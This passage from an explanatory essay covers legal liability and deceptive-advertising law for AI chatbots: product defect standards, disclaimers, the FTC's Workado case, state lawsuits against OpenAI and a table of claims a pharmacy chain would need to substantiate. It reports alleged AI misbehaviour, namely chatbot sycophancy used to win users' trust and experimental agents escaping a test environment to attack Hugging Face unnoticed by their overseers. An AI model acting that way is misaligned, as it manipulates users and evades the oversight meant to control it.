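The right-hand column of the table shows why some people worry that a standard based on expectations is circular. If products are bad for long enough, people come to expect it, and the products then meet the standard. In the Ipsos survey, 63% of people said they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway. A provider's lawyer could cite this as evidence that nobody expects a chatbot to be right. The standard would also be perverse, because a company with a terrible reputation would owe its customers less than one that had earned their trust.

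The risk-utility test avoids this problem, because the check on doses is worth the same £100,000 whatever customers expect. But injured people usually need expensive experts to prove that a better design was possible. The test also leaves the victims of the two overdoses to bear the loss when the check costs £300,000, even though the provider profits from the chatbot and could have insured itself.

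Under the EU's 1985 law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are "entitled" to expect. An English judge interpreted that word in 2001, in a case about patients who caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that a small percentage of donated blood carried the virus, and for some of the period they had no test for it. The judge still ruled that the blood was defective, because the public had not been told about the risk or accepted it, and so was entitled to expect clean blood.

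Experts' low expectations therefore didn't lower the standard. The judgment is less helpful for chatbots, because the public has heard a great deal about their mistakes. But people can know about a risk without accepting it. Diners know that some restaurants give people food poisoning, and they are still entitled to a safe meal. To avoid circularity, a court will need some evidence besides people's expectations, such as safety rules, how well similar products perform and what a simple check would cost. In practice, this would bring some of the risk-utility test into the European one.

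### What disclaimers can do

The most common disclaimer on chatbots tells users that the system can make mistakes and that they should check its answers. Under the Directive, such a disclaimer can't make a defective product safe. The preamble rules out avoiding liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". The provider also can't use its terms of service to limit its liability to an injured person. American courts generally don't let sellers of new products use such terms to avoid personal injury claims either.

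A specific warning can still matter, because a product's presentation is one of the circumstances the court considers. Suppose the chatbot responds to every question about children's doses by saying it can't help and giving the pharmacist's number. Fewer parents will get a wrong dose, and the provider will have a much better defence if one of them misuses the chatbot. A line at the bottom of the page saying "not for children" protects parents and the provider much less if the chatbot answers the question anyway.

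Disclaimers have more effect on losses that the Directive doesn't cover, such as the extra £6 for hay fever tablets, though consumer law limits unfair terms there too. A company also can't always avoid responsibility for what its chatbot says. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares for bereaved relatives. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

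### When a promise needs evidence

Product liability law applies only after somebody has suffered damage, but laws against deceptive claims can apply as soon as a company advertises. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product when it makes the claim. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices are similar, and authorities can require a trader to prove its factual claims.

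The FTC's 2025 case against Workado shows how this works for AI. The company advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent tests on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53%, which is close to chance. An editor who checked 100 blog posts would have got about 47 wrong results instead of the promised two.

The FTC alleged that Workado advertised its model as trained on a wide range of material when it was suited only to academic writing. An accuracy figure that was correct for student essays could still have misled someone who wanted to check blog posts. Zhao's point that reliability is a property of a system and its users together therefore has legal consequences, because an accuracy figure can become deceptive when a company advertises it to the wrong users.

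Workado settled, and the FTC made the order final in August 2025. The order bars the company from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, which it should already have had before it advertised. It also requires the company to keep that evidence, notify customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. It does not include a fine.

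### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about harmful products, especially to parents. The states also allege that OpenAI falsely presents ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". The allegations therefore concern three parts of the combined value, namely safety, trustworthiness and reliability.

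The harms the states allege include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with violence or suicide. They also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust. If the states prove this, it would be a serious example of what goes wrong when a company seeks trust for its own sake.

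Some of the alleged deceptions are easier to prove than others. An age rating of 12+ or 13+ is a specific claim that parents rely on, and a court can compare it with what the chatbot tells teenagers. The states also point to OpenAI's non-profit origins and to its pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research, which they say it broke. These grounds are weaker because few parents choose a chatbot for its maker's legal form, and breaking a promise doesn't by itself prove that the company never intended to keep it.

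OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into its product and that "no system can be perfect". It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and models suited to users' ages, and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The remark about perfection is true but doesn't answer the charge, because the states need to show that ChatGPT was less safe than OpenAI led people to believe, not that OpenAI promised a perfect product. Someone could also test the "industry-leading" claim by asking a range of chatbots the questions that teenagers ask.

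The eight suits are part of a larger group. Florida had already sued on 1 June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) dismisses OpenAI's page for parents with the words "Not so". *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. The temporary injunction Florida requested two weeks later would go far beyond correcting an advertisement. It would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

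Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law on 23 October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California filed a different kind of case on 16 November. Its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an attack in July, in which hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents broke out of their test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

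All of these remain allegations, and none of the cases had reached trial by early December 2026. If California succeeds, companies will have to be able to prove their claims about their internal safety practices as well as their claims about their products.

### What the pharmacy chain would have to prove

The more specific a company's commitment to reliability, safety or security, the more easily a court can treat it as a factual claim. A company generally needs no evidence for vague praise, which American lawyers call puffery, but context can make a vague phrase specific.

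| Statement about the chatbot | What a customer could reasonably take it to mean | Evidence the chain should have first |
|---|---|---|
| "The friendliest AI in town" | Very little | None |
| "AI you can trust with your medicines" | Its advice on medicines is safe to follow | Results for each type of drug, including the dangerous ones |
| "97% accurate" | It gets 97 of 100 questions like mine right | A large test on real customers' questions, using the current version |
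| "Safe for all the family" | I can ask about my child | Tests on children's doses, or a different slogan |
| "Your records are secure" | Outsiders can't easily get at them | A review of access to the records and attacks by hired experts |

Even a true test result may not support the claim. Suppose pharmacists mark 100 answers and find 97 correct. By the usual statistical standard, the chatbot's real accuracy could be as low as about 92%. The chain should also remove the figure whenever the provider replaces the language model, until someone repeats the test.

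The slogan "AI you can trust with your medicines" also affects the chain's liability for injuries. A product's presentation helps determine the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a parent whose child got ten times the right dose could cite the advertisement in court.

One objection is that this discourages companies from publishing even careful commitments, because opponents could quote them in a suit over deceptive claims. A chain that promises nothing runs little risk of such a suit, but it can still face product liability, and leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The chain could instead publish a narrower claim, less impressive than the slogan but provable, for example that pharmacists checked 3,000 answers about blood thinners in March and found none that were dangerous.
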